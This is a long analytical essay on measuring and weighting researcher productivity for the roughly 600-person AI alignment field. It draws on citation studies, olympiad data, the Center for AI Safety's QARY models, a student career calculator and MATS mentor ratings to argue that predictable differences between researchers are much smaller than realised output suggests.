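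Price's law also can't hold consistently across field sizes. If two identical fields of 600 merge, and 24 people in each do half the work, then 48 people do half the work of the merged field, but the square root of 1,200 is only 35. The law therefore makes inequality depend on where someone draws the boundary of the field. For a lognormal distribution to fit the law, σ would have to be 1.28 for 100 researchers, 1.74 for 600 and 2.33 for 10,000. Kyvik's 20% agrees with the law only for a group of about 25. The law may describe some small specialities tolerably well, but there is no good reason to use it for a field of 600.

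### What papers and citations measure

A plain paper count gives every co-author full credit for each paper, which can produce strange results in fields with large teams. Delabays and Tyloo found bumps in the counts for two physics journals at points that matched ATLAS and CMS, large detector collaborations at CERN whose members appear together on many papers.

Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2010), in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, split the credit equally among coauthors instead. Each of four coauthors gets a quarter of a "paper share". To calculate "citation shares", they divide a paper's citations by the average for its journal and year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and then split the result. If the four-author paper has twice the average number of citations, each author gets half a citation share. Petersen,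 Wang and Stanley acknowledge that equal splits give some authors too much credit and others too little.

Dividing credit among co-authors can raise or lower σ, depending on who works in large teams. A researcher with 20 papers, each with ten authors, has ten times as many papers as a researcher with two papers, each with two authors, but only twice as many paper shares. If the most prolific alignment researchers are senior people who add their names to the work of large groups, plain counts will exaggerate the inequality.

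Total citations are usually more unequal than paper counts because they also depend on how much attention each paper receives, and independent variances add on the logarithmic scale. Suppose paper counts have σ = 1 and each paper draws its citations from the lognormal with σ = 1.1 that Rodríguez Navarro and Brito simulated. Then σ for total citations would be about 1.18 for people with around five papers each and 1.05 for people with around twenty. These figures assume no lasting differences in the quality of people's papers. Rodríguez Navarro and Brito consider citations well correlated with scientific importance across large sets of papers, but reject using them to assess individual papers or researchers.

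Other indexes compress the differences. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each, and it tends to rise with the square root of total citations. Taking a square root halves the log-spread, so a field with σ = 1.2 in citations would have about 0.6 in h-index, for the same people and papers. Mittermeir and Knorr noted in *Scientific productivity and accumulative advantage* that the proportion of scientists who produce a given share of output varies with the index. An estimate of σ is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which index it was calculated from.

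Quality in the effort model is contribution per year, but many studies count papers over a whole career or a fixed window, in which some people were active for much longer than others. Aguinis and colleagues deliberately included researchers at every level of experience, while Petersen and colleagues tried to keep only completed careers. If σ is 1 for total papers and the number of active years has an independent log-spread of 0.5, then σ for the yearly rate is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. This is one reason to suspect that a σ of 1 is a bit too high.

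### Researchers who publish nothing

Most of these samples leave out the least productive researchers. As Zener noticed, Lotka could only count names that appeared in an index, and everyone in Aguinis and colleagues' research data has at least one paper in a leading journal. A lognormal distribution couldn't include people with a count of zero anyway, because zero has no logarithm.

Many researchers can have no recorded publications. Slovenia had 30,630 registered researchers when Perc collected his data, of whom 8,359, or 27%, had at least one publication in the Web of Science database. If output among those 8,359 were lognormal with σ = 1, their top 10% would produce 39% of it. The top 10% of everyone on the register would produce 74%, and fitting a lognormal to the whole register from that share would give σ = 1.94. This is an extreme case because the register includes inactive researchers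 and laboratory staff, but it shows how much the estimate of σ depends on who is counted.

The figure of 600 for alignment comes from the staff of safety organisations, so it presumably includes engineers, managers and newcomers with no papers. It would be wrong to leave them out, because N includes them, or to treat them all as having zero output, because some of them do work that makes other people's papers possible.

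The number of real zeros affects the middle of the field, even when the shares at the top are known. Both of Kyvik's figures fit a faculty in which 23% produced nothing and the rest followed a lognormal with σ = 0.65, though they don't establish that this was the actual distribution. A field of 600 with this distribution would have 138 people with a quality of zero, and its median researcher would have a quality of 0.82, compared with 0.61 in the running example, which has no zeros.

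## Separating lasting ability from luck

In the running example, σ = 1 describes realised output, which is what researchers actually produced, including the effect of luck. People who hire or fund researchers have to choose before that output exists, so they can only act on expected quality, the best estimate of someone's quality from the information available at that point. Expected quality varies less across researchers than realised output does, often much less.

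A lottery is the extreme case. A few tickets win nearly all the money, but every ticket is worth the same before the draw. Suppose research worked like that, and each of the 600 researchers drew their output at random every year from the same lognormal distribution with σ = 1. The luckiest 60 would do 39% of the work in the first year. If a funder then gave those 60 people long contracts, they would do about 10% of the work the next year.

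### Past and predictable performance

*How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 literature review by Daniel and Todd, collects figures on top performers' share of the total in various fields. Some come from raw data and others from fitted distributions.

| Measure | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equity held by founders in the start-up programme Y Combinator | | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 68% | 46% |
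| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Physicists' career citations | 34% | 7% |
| Physicists' career papers | 24% | 4% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 16% | 2% |

The last row corrects figures from Daniel and Todd, who give 31% and 3.7% for these jobs. They also report that output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.318 times the mean, and the shares for that distribution are half as large. (They warned readers that they hadn't checked their spreadsheets very carefully.) They used the 3.7% to argue that a heavy-tailed distribution can look much like a thin-tailed one even at the top 1%, since the figure for physicists' papers is 4.0%. With the correction, the physicists' figure is about twice the cooks'.

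All these shares describe past performance, and predictable performance can be distributed differently. Suppose performance is the product of a measurable factor, X, and an independent, unmeasurable factor, X′. The forecast for a person is then their X times the average of X′, so the forecasts are exactly as unequal as X. If X is normally distributed intelligence and X′ is lognormal luck, performance will be heavy-tailed and intelligence will predict it, but the forecasts will be thin-tailed. A test can therefore correlate with success in a very unequal field without identifying anyone whose expected performance is many times the average.

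Science was the only field where Daniel and Todd found direct evidence that forecasts are heavy-tailed too. They guessed that the same is true of most complex work, but said this guess relied more on "priors and broad gestalt impressions of the world" than on the studies they had reviewed. The review left them slightly less confident than before that very unequal forecasts are common. Todd's later 80,000 Hours summary, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, similarly concludes that future output is still heavy-tailed in some important fields, but usually less so than past data suggest.

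One reader objected to the label "heavy-tailed" because it covers distributions that hardly differ from a normal distribution. For example, in a lognormal with σ = 0.32, the top 1% account for only 2.2% of the total. This is a good reason to work with σ instead of the label.

### Which sources of inequality carry over to alignment

The abilities that Shockley multiplied together to explain research output should matter as much in alignment research as in physics, since producing a paper takes much the same steps in both. They also make output partly predictable. Daniel and Todd give an example in which performance is the product of 100 independent factors, 50 of them measurable. If all the factors have the same spread on a log scale, the measurable ones account for half of the variance in log performance, and forecasts based on them have 1/√2, or about 71%, of the log-spread of performance.

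Chains of steps have a similar effect. The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, describes production in which one failed step ruins the product. Someone who gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks, while someone who manages 90% per step will finish 12%. This probably applies to a proof or a security argument, where a single error can be fatal. It applies less to exploratory work, where people still learn something from a failed experiment.

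Cumulative advantage makes lasting ability harder to separate from luck. A researcher whose first paper does well gets better collaborators, more money and more attention, which make the next success more likely. The money and collaborators help the person do more good research, so this part of the inequality is real. But somebody else given the same money would have produced much of the increase, so a planner shouldn't credit it all to the individual. The extra attention may add citations without adding any research.

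Winner-takes-most markets also exaggerate differences. If everyone cites the best paper on a subject, the second-best may get a tenth of the citations despite being nearly as good. Several readers of the review raised this problem. One asked whether a funder should pay 1,000 times as much for a scientist with 1,000 times the citations. Another pointed out that scientists worry about a rival publishing first, although it matters little to the world whether a result appears this week or next. If alignment research is worth doing because of what people learn from it, measures of productivity should exclude most of this inequality.

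One author replied that some alignment work might matter only if it influences DeepMind, which would make it even closer to winner-takes-most than academic science. A planner who believes this should use a larger σ for that work.

### A stable factor and random timing

The main evidence for predictable inequality in science comes from a study of physicists by Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They started with the 236,884 people who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and no long gaps. They measured a paper's impact by how many citations it had ten years after publication.

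Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Most physicists publish it within 20 years of starting, because that is when they publish most of their papers. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same as in the real careers.

The size of the peak was more predictable. A model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write did not fit the data, so Sinatra and colleagues gave each scientist a constant Q (unrelated to the Q that stands for quality-weighted effort elsewhere):

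citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution regardless of who wrote it. Both p and Q are roughly lognormal. The variance of log p is 0.93 and the variance of log Q is 0.21, so Q explains only 18% of the variance in log citations for a single paper. Over a whole career, luck mostly averages out. The median scientist in the fitted model has 28 papers, and at that number luck would contribute about 0.05 of the 0.77 variance in log total citations.

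The rest of the 0.77 comes from differences in Q (0.21), differences in the number of papers (0.33) and the correlation between them (0.18). Daniel and Todd attribute the variation in total citations mainly to Q, but by these figures the number of papers contributes more.

Q also seems to last. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. Estimates of Q from the early years identified future Nobel laureates better than total citations did, while the number of papers was barely better than guessing.

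The forecasts for individuals were less impressive. Sinatra and colleagues used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index after 40 papers, and the true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists. If the model's error bars were right, the figure would be about 95%. Daniel and Todd note that an h-index is also easier to forecast than future work, because it includes citations to papers the person has already written. The method needs ten years of citations, so estimating Q from someone's first six years of work means waiting 16 years.

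The main sample is also selective, because everybody in it stayed in physics for decades. It omits people who left early, whose output probably varied more. The log-spread of career papers in this sample is only 0.57, lower than in most of the data that gave the range of 0.7 to 1.2 for σ.

### Reputation instead of ability

A scientist's Q can be stable without measuring ability. Q measures how the scientific community sees their output. Sinatra told Northeastern University's *New study* that it is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and could reflect someone's institution, location or gender.

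Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, showed that citations could look much the same if nobody had any ability, because early luck can grow into a lasting advantage. In his simulation, 1,000 identical scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first round of citations is assigned to papers at random. In each later round, nine-tenths of new citations are copied from earlier ones, and the rest are self-citations. A citation is more likely to be copied if the scientist it cites already has many. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers after 20 rounds, which represent ten years. The chance of this would be about 0.2% if impact were random.

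Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues drew one of the curves for their luck-only model incorrectly. In his simulated data, the correct curve is much closer to the Q model's, although the Q model still fits better.

Authors certainly copy citations. A made-up reference in a publisher's template collected 400 citations from authors who forgot to delete it, and a study of repeated misprints suggests that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers' reference lists. But copying can't be the whole explanation. Simkin found six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, on a list of very highly cited scientists that contains fewer than 1% of mathematicians. That is far more than chance would give, although the list misses most of the winners.

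The random timing of a scientist's best paper is further evidence against the reputation explanation. If reputation builds up over a career and attracts citations, later papers should do better than earlier ones, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such trend after accounting for productivity. Scientists in Simkin's simulation publish all their papers at once, so it can't test this result. Q probably reflects a fair amount of ability, along with some reputation and institutional advantage that nobody has separated out.

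*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the Q model also fits careers in other creative fields. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) presents evidence that a person's Q rises for limited periods rather than staying constant. These streaks start at random, and a scientist's two best papers tend to be close together in time because of them. Someone who hires a researcher during a hot streak will overestimate that researcher's future output.

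### Olympiad scores and later careers

Citation records don't help with people who haven't published yet. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) instead used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly competition for high-school students. The competition has six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. The study followed all 4,710 people whose last olympiad was between 1981 and 2000, and recorded their mathematics PhDs, papers, citations and prizes.

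Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. The average score was 16, so a participant with full marks would have about twice as many papers and three times as many citations as an average scorer. That difference is substantial but far smaller than the differences in actual output. Points on the harder problems were more predictive than points on the easier ones.

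The contrast was much greater for exceptional achievement. Among people with mathematics PhDs, gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the top ten programmes. That ratio is based on very few people, since only 0.2% of participants won a Fields Medal. The medal also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who show promise early.

Agarwal and Gaule gave reasons why the scores might have predicted nothing. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them within hours and without access to the literature, whereas researchers must also come up with questions. The scores also don't measure differences in opportunity. Participants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from high-income countries. Such gaps in output could last a whole career even between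 equally talented people.

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the test to five subjects and 2,125 winners of major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won such a prize, roughly 75 times the rate for graduates of ten leading universities. The result doesn't generalise well to other subjects. They found one prizewinner from the chemistry olympiad and none from biology. Past participants of any olympiad made up only 5% of the prizewinners. Some of the rest were at school when the competitions were small or didn't exist, but an employer who hired only medallists would still miss most of the best scientists.

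A broader review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), found even less overlap between early and late success. It concluded that among top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. Early performance can still be a useful predictor. If an early measure correlates with adult performance at 0.5, only about 13% of the people in the top 1% on the early measure will reach the top 1% as adults, but that is 13 times the base rate.

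Güllich and colleagues, quoted in The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*, also claim that among the very best, peak performance is negatively associated with early performance. If this is true of researchers, early results would be a poor way to choose between candidates who are already outstanding. They could still be useful across a field of 600 researchers, most of whom are not among the best in the world.

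### The correction

The size of the correction to σ depends on how much of the inequality lasts and how well employers can predict the lasting part. Suppose the logarithm of a researcher's output is the sum of ability and luck:

ln(output) = a + l

The two are independent and normally distributed, and a has a standard deviation of σ_a. At hiring, an employer combines everything they know about a candidate into one score z, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the field. The score has a correlation of ρ with ability and is unrelated to luck. The best guess of a candidate's ability is then

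average of a + ρσ_a z

Some uncertainty about ability remains, and all the uncertainty about luck, but it is equally large for every candidate. It therefore raises everybody's expected output by the same factor, which disappears when we set the average quality to 1:

expected quality = exp(ρσ_a z − ρ²σ_a²/2)

The logarithm of this expression is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ρσ_a, so expected quality is lognormal with that log-spread.

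In the running example, realised output has σ = 1. If we assume that half of its variance is lasting ability, σ_a = √0.5, or about 0.71. If we also assume that employers can predict that ability with ρ = 0.5, the log-spread of expected quality is 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35.

| | Log-spread | Median quality | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised output | 1 | 0.61 | 39% | 9% |
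| Lasting ability | 0.71 | 0.78 | 28% | 5% |
| Expected quality at hiring | 0.35 | 0.94 | 18% | 2% |

The 60 researchers who turn out to be most productive do the work of 233 average researchers, but the 60 with the best forecasts would do the work of only 106. The median rises from 0.61 to 0.94 because expected quality includes the chance that a candidate with an ordinary score will turn out to be exceptional.

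Forecasts for individuals are still very uncertain. A candidate who scores two standard deviations above average has twice the expected quality of one with an average score, but their actual ability could easily be 1.8 times higher or lower than the best guess.

### How far to trust the half and the 0.5

Sinatra's estimates suggest that the half is about right for a fairly short record. Among scientists with six or seven papers each, Q and luck would contribute equally to the variance of log average citations. Luck would contribute more for shorter records and less for longer ones. But part of Q is probably reputation, and this comparison ignores differences in the number of papers. Nobody knows how much of those differences is due to ability.

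The estimates also give a rough idea of what ρ = 0.5 means. On a log scale, the ten-year citation count of a single paper would have a correlation of 0.43 with its author's Q, and the average for two papers would have a correlation of 0.56. So ρ = 0.5 assumes that an employer knows about as much about a candidate's Q as they would from the ten-year citation counts of one or two of the candidate's papers. That may be optimistic for someone who has just finished a degree.

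Studies of ordinary jobs have found correlations both above and below 0.5 between selection measures and job performance. Daniel and Todd report one meta-analysis in which performance had a correlation of 0.65 with general mental ability and 0.58 with interviews. Two other meta-analyses, using broadly the same data but different statistical corrections, put the correlation for mental ability at 0.51 and 0.22. Alignment organisations mostly choose between people who have already passed several academic selections, and differences between such similar candidates are harder to predict.

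The olympiad study provides a more direct check, because it gives an estimate of ρσ_a without separate values for ρ and σ_a. Scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so a difference of one standard deviation changes log papers by about 11 × 0.026, or 0.29, and log citations by about 11 × 0.043, or 0.47. The running example's 0.35 lies between them. The agreement is partly luck, since the study includes participants who left mathematics and an olympiad score is only one of the things an employer might know, but it suggests that 0.35 is a reasonable size.

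Other assumptions give the following shares for the top tenth by expected quality, with σ = 1 for realised output throughout:

| Part of the variance that is lasting ability | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
| 90% | 16% | 21% | 27% |

If all candidates looked identical, the share would be 10%. Even the most favourable combination in the table gives a share well below the 39% for realised output.

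Forecasts improve once people have a publication record. With 20 papers, the correlation with Q would be about 0.90, and multiplying this by σ_a = 0.71 gives a log-spread of 0.64. A funder choosing among established researchers can therefore expect much larger differences than an employer choosing among newcomers. In a field as young as alignment, though, few people have 20 papers old enough for their citations to be informative.

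## Giving each researcher a weight

A log-spread of 0.35 describes how much expected quality varies among new researchers, but a planner also has to decide which researchers get a weight of 2 and which get 0.5. People have based such weights on judgments about trade-offs, publication records, pay, and ratings by mentors or employers. The spreads from the previous section are a useful check on all of these methods. If a method's weights have a log-spread far above 0.35 for new researchers, or 0.64 for those with 20 papers, they probably reflect luck or measure something other than expected quality.

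### Judged trade-offs

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published models of field-building programmes, which try to bring people into AI safety research or move them to more useful topics. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning (ML) community, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making ML systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

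Three weights convert other work into this unit:

- Scientist-equivalence depends on the job. A research scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
- Ability compares the researcher with the ML average.
- Relevance compares the topic with adversarial robustness. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model, counts as 10.

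Each weight is an exchange rate between hours of otherwise similar work. Giving professors a 10 means being willing to trade one hour of a professor's time for ten hours of a scientist's. One person's QARYs are then

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (time × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral runs over 60 years, and a programme's benefit is the difference between the totals with and without it.

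The discount makes research done next year worth 20% less than research done now, so one year of research today is worth about six years of research eight years from now. The Center for AI Safety argues that new topics in ML often grow exponentially, so early researchers work on more neglected problems and have more influence on a topic's direction. The Center acknowledges that this is contested, because the most useful safety research may need more advanced models than exist today. With the discount, even an endless career is worth only 1/−ln(0.8), or about 4.5 present-day years.

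The model's most cost-effective programme was a $5,200 social event on ML safety at NeurIPS, a large ML conference. The intermediate totals that the Center for AI Safety published make it possible to retrace the calculation:

1. About 300 people attend, counting anyone who stays for more than five minutes.
2. The average attendee is worth 2.2 scientists, because professors count as 10. That makes 660 scientist-equivalents.
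3. Everyone has an ability of 1.
4. The event raises the average relevance of attendees' later research by 0.051, from 0.206 to 0.257.
5. After discounting and the smaller adjustments, 60 years of research are worth about 4.3.

Multiplying these gives 660 × 1 × 0.051 × 4.3, or about 145 QARYs. The published figure is 150, and the difference is due to rounding. Dividing 150 by the cost gives 29,000 QARYs per million dollars. A reader who found the relevance figures in the code was surprised that a social could be worth half a QARY per attendee. That does seem high, since someone who stays for five minutes counts as an attendee.

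The other programmes did much less well:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in ML safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
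| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The highest result is over 6,000 times the lowest. Cost per participant explains much of this gap, since the social event cost about $15 per person. Relevance has a large effect too. When the Center modelled a hypothetical prize on a topic with a relevance of 100 instead of 10, it got 490 QARYs for $50,000.

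Ability has surprisingly little effect. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares the student programmes with a baseline in which a funder pays a scientist $500,000 to study trojans for a year instead of something irrelevant. The scientist's ability of 10 and the topic's relevance of 10 give 100 QARYs, or 84 after discounting and a small productivity adjustment. A reply in the discussion thread confirmed that the model multiplied 10 for relevance by 10 for ability. A reader later reported that every ability parameter in the published code was set to 1 and asked where the 10 came from, but nobody answered.

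The reader was at least partly right. The Center for AI Safety says that ability is always 1 for the events and prizes aimed at professionals, because these programmes don't select their participants. But the baseline must include the factor of 10 somewhere, because with an ability of 1 it would come to 8.4 QARYs instead of 84. For the student programmes, the stated average abilities are between 0.9 and 1.1, except for 1.5 among PhD students in the student group. Even if the code applied those values, they could change the comparison by a factor of 1.7 at most. The quality adjustment among the real programmes therefore depends almost entirely on job title, topic and timing.

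A footnote to the student analysis gives a reason for keeping ability close to 1: researchers' abilities might look several orders of magnitude apart once their publication records exist, but it is doubtful that anyone could be nearly so confident beforehand. This is consistent with the gap between realised output and expected quality in the running example. It is harder to reconcile with the baseline's scientist, because only one or two people in the field of 600 would have a realised output ten times the average, and no employer could reliably identify them in advance.

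Scientist-equivalence has the opposite problem. Suppose the 600 researchers are 30 professors, 250 scientists, 200 engineers and 120 PhD students. They add up to 582 scientist-equivalents, and the 30 professors account for 300 of them. The log-spread from job titles alone is 1.36, compared with 1 for realised output in the running example, even before allowing for differences between people with the same job. The weights also treat one professor as equal to a hundred engineers, and it's hard to believe that an alignment team would swap a hundred engineers for one professor.

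Weights based on judged trade-offs at least make the assumptions visible, and they can cover people who have never published. Their typical error comes from multiplying guesses. If three independent weights are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3^√3). The Center for AI Safety based its relevance figures on asking practitioners what participants worked on before and after each programme, and conceded that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter".

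### Publication records

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania took a more empirical approach in a career calculator, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, that estimates the value of becoming an AI safety researcher. Its productivity weights come from Kyvik's Norwegian data. The less prolific half of the faculty produced about 15% of the output, so each averaged 0.15/0.5, or 0.30 of the mean. The calculator uses 0.30 for a researcher's first two years, 0.70 for the next two and 0.80 after that. Under its default assumptions, a student who graduates in 2029 works for 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrives and contributes 2 × 0.30 + 1.6 × 0.70, or about 1.7 quality-weighted years.

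The post now has a correction at the top, dated 18 May 2026. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, had pointed out that the post gave the group's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.75% instead of 25%. The post also cited a January 2026 forecast that didn't exist, which the same member pointed out. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, wrote that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Neither mistake affects the productivity weights, but the weights have other problems.

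The main problem is that Kyvik ranked people by output, whereas the calculator uses the result to weight them by seniority. Everyone in Kyvik's figures had tenure, so the bottom half were established academics who published little, and their average of 0.30 isn't evidence about people in their first job. New researchers may well produce less than experienced ones, but estimating how much less requires data on the same people at different stages of their careers.

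Ranking researchers by past output also mistakes bad luck for low ability. In the running example, the bottom half by realised output average 0.32 in the period used for the ranking, but the same people average 0.62 in the next. The calculator's 0.30 would therefore be too low a forecast even for Kyvik's own professors.

The calculator also never gives anyone a weight of 1, although 1 is supposed to be the average. If 200 of the 600 researchers were in their first two years, 150 in the next two and 250 beyond that, the field would have Q = 365 and an average weight of 0.61. Anyone using these weights to calculate a newcomer's share of the total needs to apply them to the whole field, because comparing the newcomer's weighted years with everyone else's unweighted years makes the share too small by a factor of 1.6.

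A better method would compare researchers with others of similar experience, then shrink the differences to allow for luck. On the running example's assumptions, someone whose output has been r times the average should get a weight of

weight = exp(0.5 ln r + 0.125) = 1.13 √r

A researcher with four times the average output gets a weight of 2.3, and one with a quarter of the average gets 0.57, so a 16-fold difference in output becomes a 4-fold difference in weight. The exponent on r would be closer to 1 for a longer record, because luck affects it less.

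Even with this correction, anyone without papers gets a weight of 0, including researchers whose companies keep their work private. A planner could give such people a weight of 1 until there is other evidence about them.

### Pay

Growth economists often avoid individual weights. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. If employers pay people in proportion to what they produce, a researcher who is twice as productive is paid twice as much and so counts twice as much in this measure.

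As an example with invented salaries, suppose the field of 600 has 300 people at non-profits earning $150,000 each, 200 at AI companies earning $600,000 and 100 students earning $50,000. Total pay is $170 million. Dividing by a skilled wage of $150,000 gives 1,133 effective researchers. After rescaling so that the average is 1, company researchers have a quality of 2.1, non-profit researchers 0.53 and students 0.18. Company researchers, who are a third of the field, therefore do 71% of the work.

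Salary-based weights could be right only if companies were paying for alignment research itself. A researcher who can train large models is also useful for building products, so an alignment team has to match what product teams would offer. An equally good alignment researcher with mainly theoretical skills gets no such offer and earns less. Pay would then measure the commercial value of a researcher's next-best job. Some of the difference may still reflect ability that is useful in both kinds of work, but nobody can tell how much from salaries alone.

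People who care about a problem will also work on it for less. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report a survey asking alumni of MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, when the actual stipend was $40, and 35% would have taken part for nothing. MATS then lowered the stipend to $30, which made room for about 18 more scholars. Dividing spending by a fixed wage would treat the cut as a 25% fall in each scholar's quality. The true minimum for applicants is probably higher than the survey average, because the alumni answered knowing how useful the programme had been, and people who found $40 too low had never joined. But some very capable people are clearly willing to work for much less than they could earn elsewhere.

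The same retrospective reports how people valued their own time. MATS asked scholars and mentors how large a grant would have been as useful to them as their meetings with a research manager, and how many productive hours those meetings had added. Among those who reported extra hours, mentors valued an hour at $690 and scholars at $160. With these figures as weights, one mentor would count as 4.3 scholars. Dividing the total grant value by the total hours gives $677 and $80, which would make one mentor count as more than eight scholars. The meetings had benefits besides extra hours, and mentors may have higher-paying jobs, as Rocket and colleagues point out.

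Dividing a research budget by a wage also overstates the number of researchers when the budget includes equipment. If an AI company spends $1 billion on computing for research, dividing that by a $150,000 wage adds 6,667 researchers who don't exist. Computing may well contribute to alignment research, including through AI systems that do some of the work, but a human wage is the wrong way to convert it. Pay is most informative within one organisation, among people who do similar jobs and could all leave for similar ones, though fixed pay grades can hide large differences even there.

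### Ratings by mentors and employers

People who have worked closely with a researcher know things that don't show up in publications or pay. Halfway through the same MATS programme, mentors gave 56 scholars marks out of 10. The averages were 7.4 for depth of technical skill, 6.9 for breadth of knowledge, 7.2 for research taste (judgement about which directions to pursue) and 8.1 for whether the scholar should get support to continue.

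These ratings don't work as weights. If the average is 8.1 and the maximum is 10, a scholar with the highest rating would count for only 23% more than the average scholar. In another MATS cohort, mentors gave 46% of the research projects a 9 or 10, so the scale could hardly distinguish excellent projects from very good ones. Tests can have the same problem. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of accepted scholars got a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants.

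Questions about specific achievements separate people better. Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 scholars could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organisation. To turn this into weights, we can treat the answers as a rough ranking and then apply the log-spread of 0.35 that the running example uses for expected quality:

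| Group | Scholars | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Could found an organisation | 9 | 1.62 |
| Everyone in between | 34 | 0.99 |
| Not expected to manage a first-author paper | 13 | 0.60 |

The weights are relative to the average scholar, not the average researcher in the field. They also depend on the assumption that anyone who could found an organisation could write a paper, which may be false, since the two need different skills. But the method uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether an 8 is twice as good as a 4.

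MATS expects much larger differences. It believes that most of the programme's expected impact comes from the most promising applicants, and it accepted 15% of the 429 who applied. For the top 15% of applicants to account for half of all expected impact, the log-spread of expected quality would have to be 1.04, about three times the running example's. Applicants vary more than people who already have research jobs, so some of this extra spread is plausible. We can't use the mentors' ratings to check this, because they cover only the applicants who were accepted.

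Mentors also differ in how generous they are. With about 20 mentors and 56 rated scholars, each mentor rated fewer than three people on average, so a scholar with a 9 may just have had a more generous mentor. Mentors may also overrate scholars who work on projects the mentors proposed. For a later cohort, MATS decided who could continue based largely on mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of research plans. The review is a useful second opinion because the reviewers don't know whose plan they are reading.

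When choosing mentors, MATS asked advisors to rate them out of 10. It set cut-offs at 5 and 7, partly according to how many scholars it wanted to accept, and paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected research areas. This is a sensible way to select mentors, but ratings can put people on the correct side of a cut-off without accurately measuring how much they differ, which is also necessary for setting weights.

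Employer surveys come even less close to giving each researcher a weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on interviews with team leads, founders and hiring managers, and reports that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. It describes itself as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

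These employers are describing scarcity. A Mandarin speaker may be very valuable to an organisation that has none, and much less so to one that has five. A related problem affects surveys in which organisations name the sum they would need in return for losing a recent hire. That sum includes the cost of finding a replacement and the managers' time it would take, neither of which is part of the hire's research output.

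### Checking a set of weights

Relevance should have its own column. A researcher with a quality of 2 who spends half the year on alignment and half on an unrelated product contributes as much alignment research as an average full-time researcher, but could double that contribution by working on alignment full-time. A single combined weight of 1 would hide this. Disagreements about relevance can also affect the total more than disagreements about anything else. For the trojan prize, the Center for AI Safety assumed that half of the participants' research had a relevance of 10 and half had 0.1. If the field of 600 were split like that, 300 people would do 99% of the useful work, even if the other 300 were just as able. It is therefore worth calculating Q twice, once with everyone's relevance set to 1 and once with the relevance weights.

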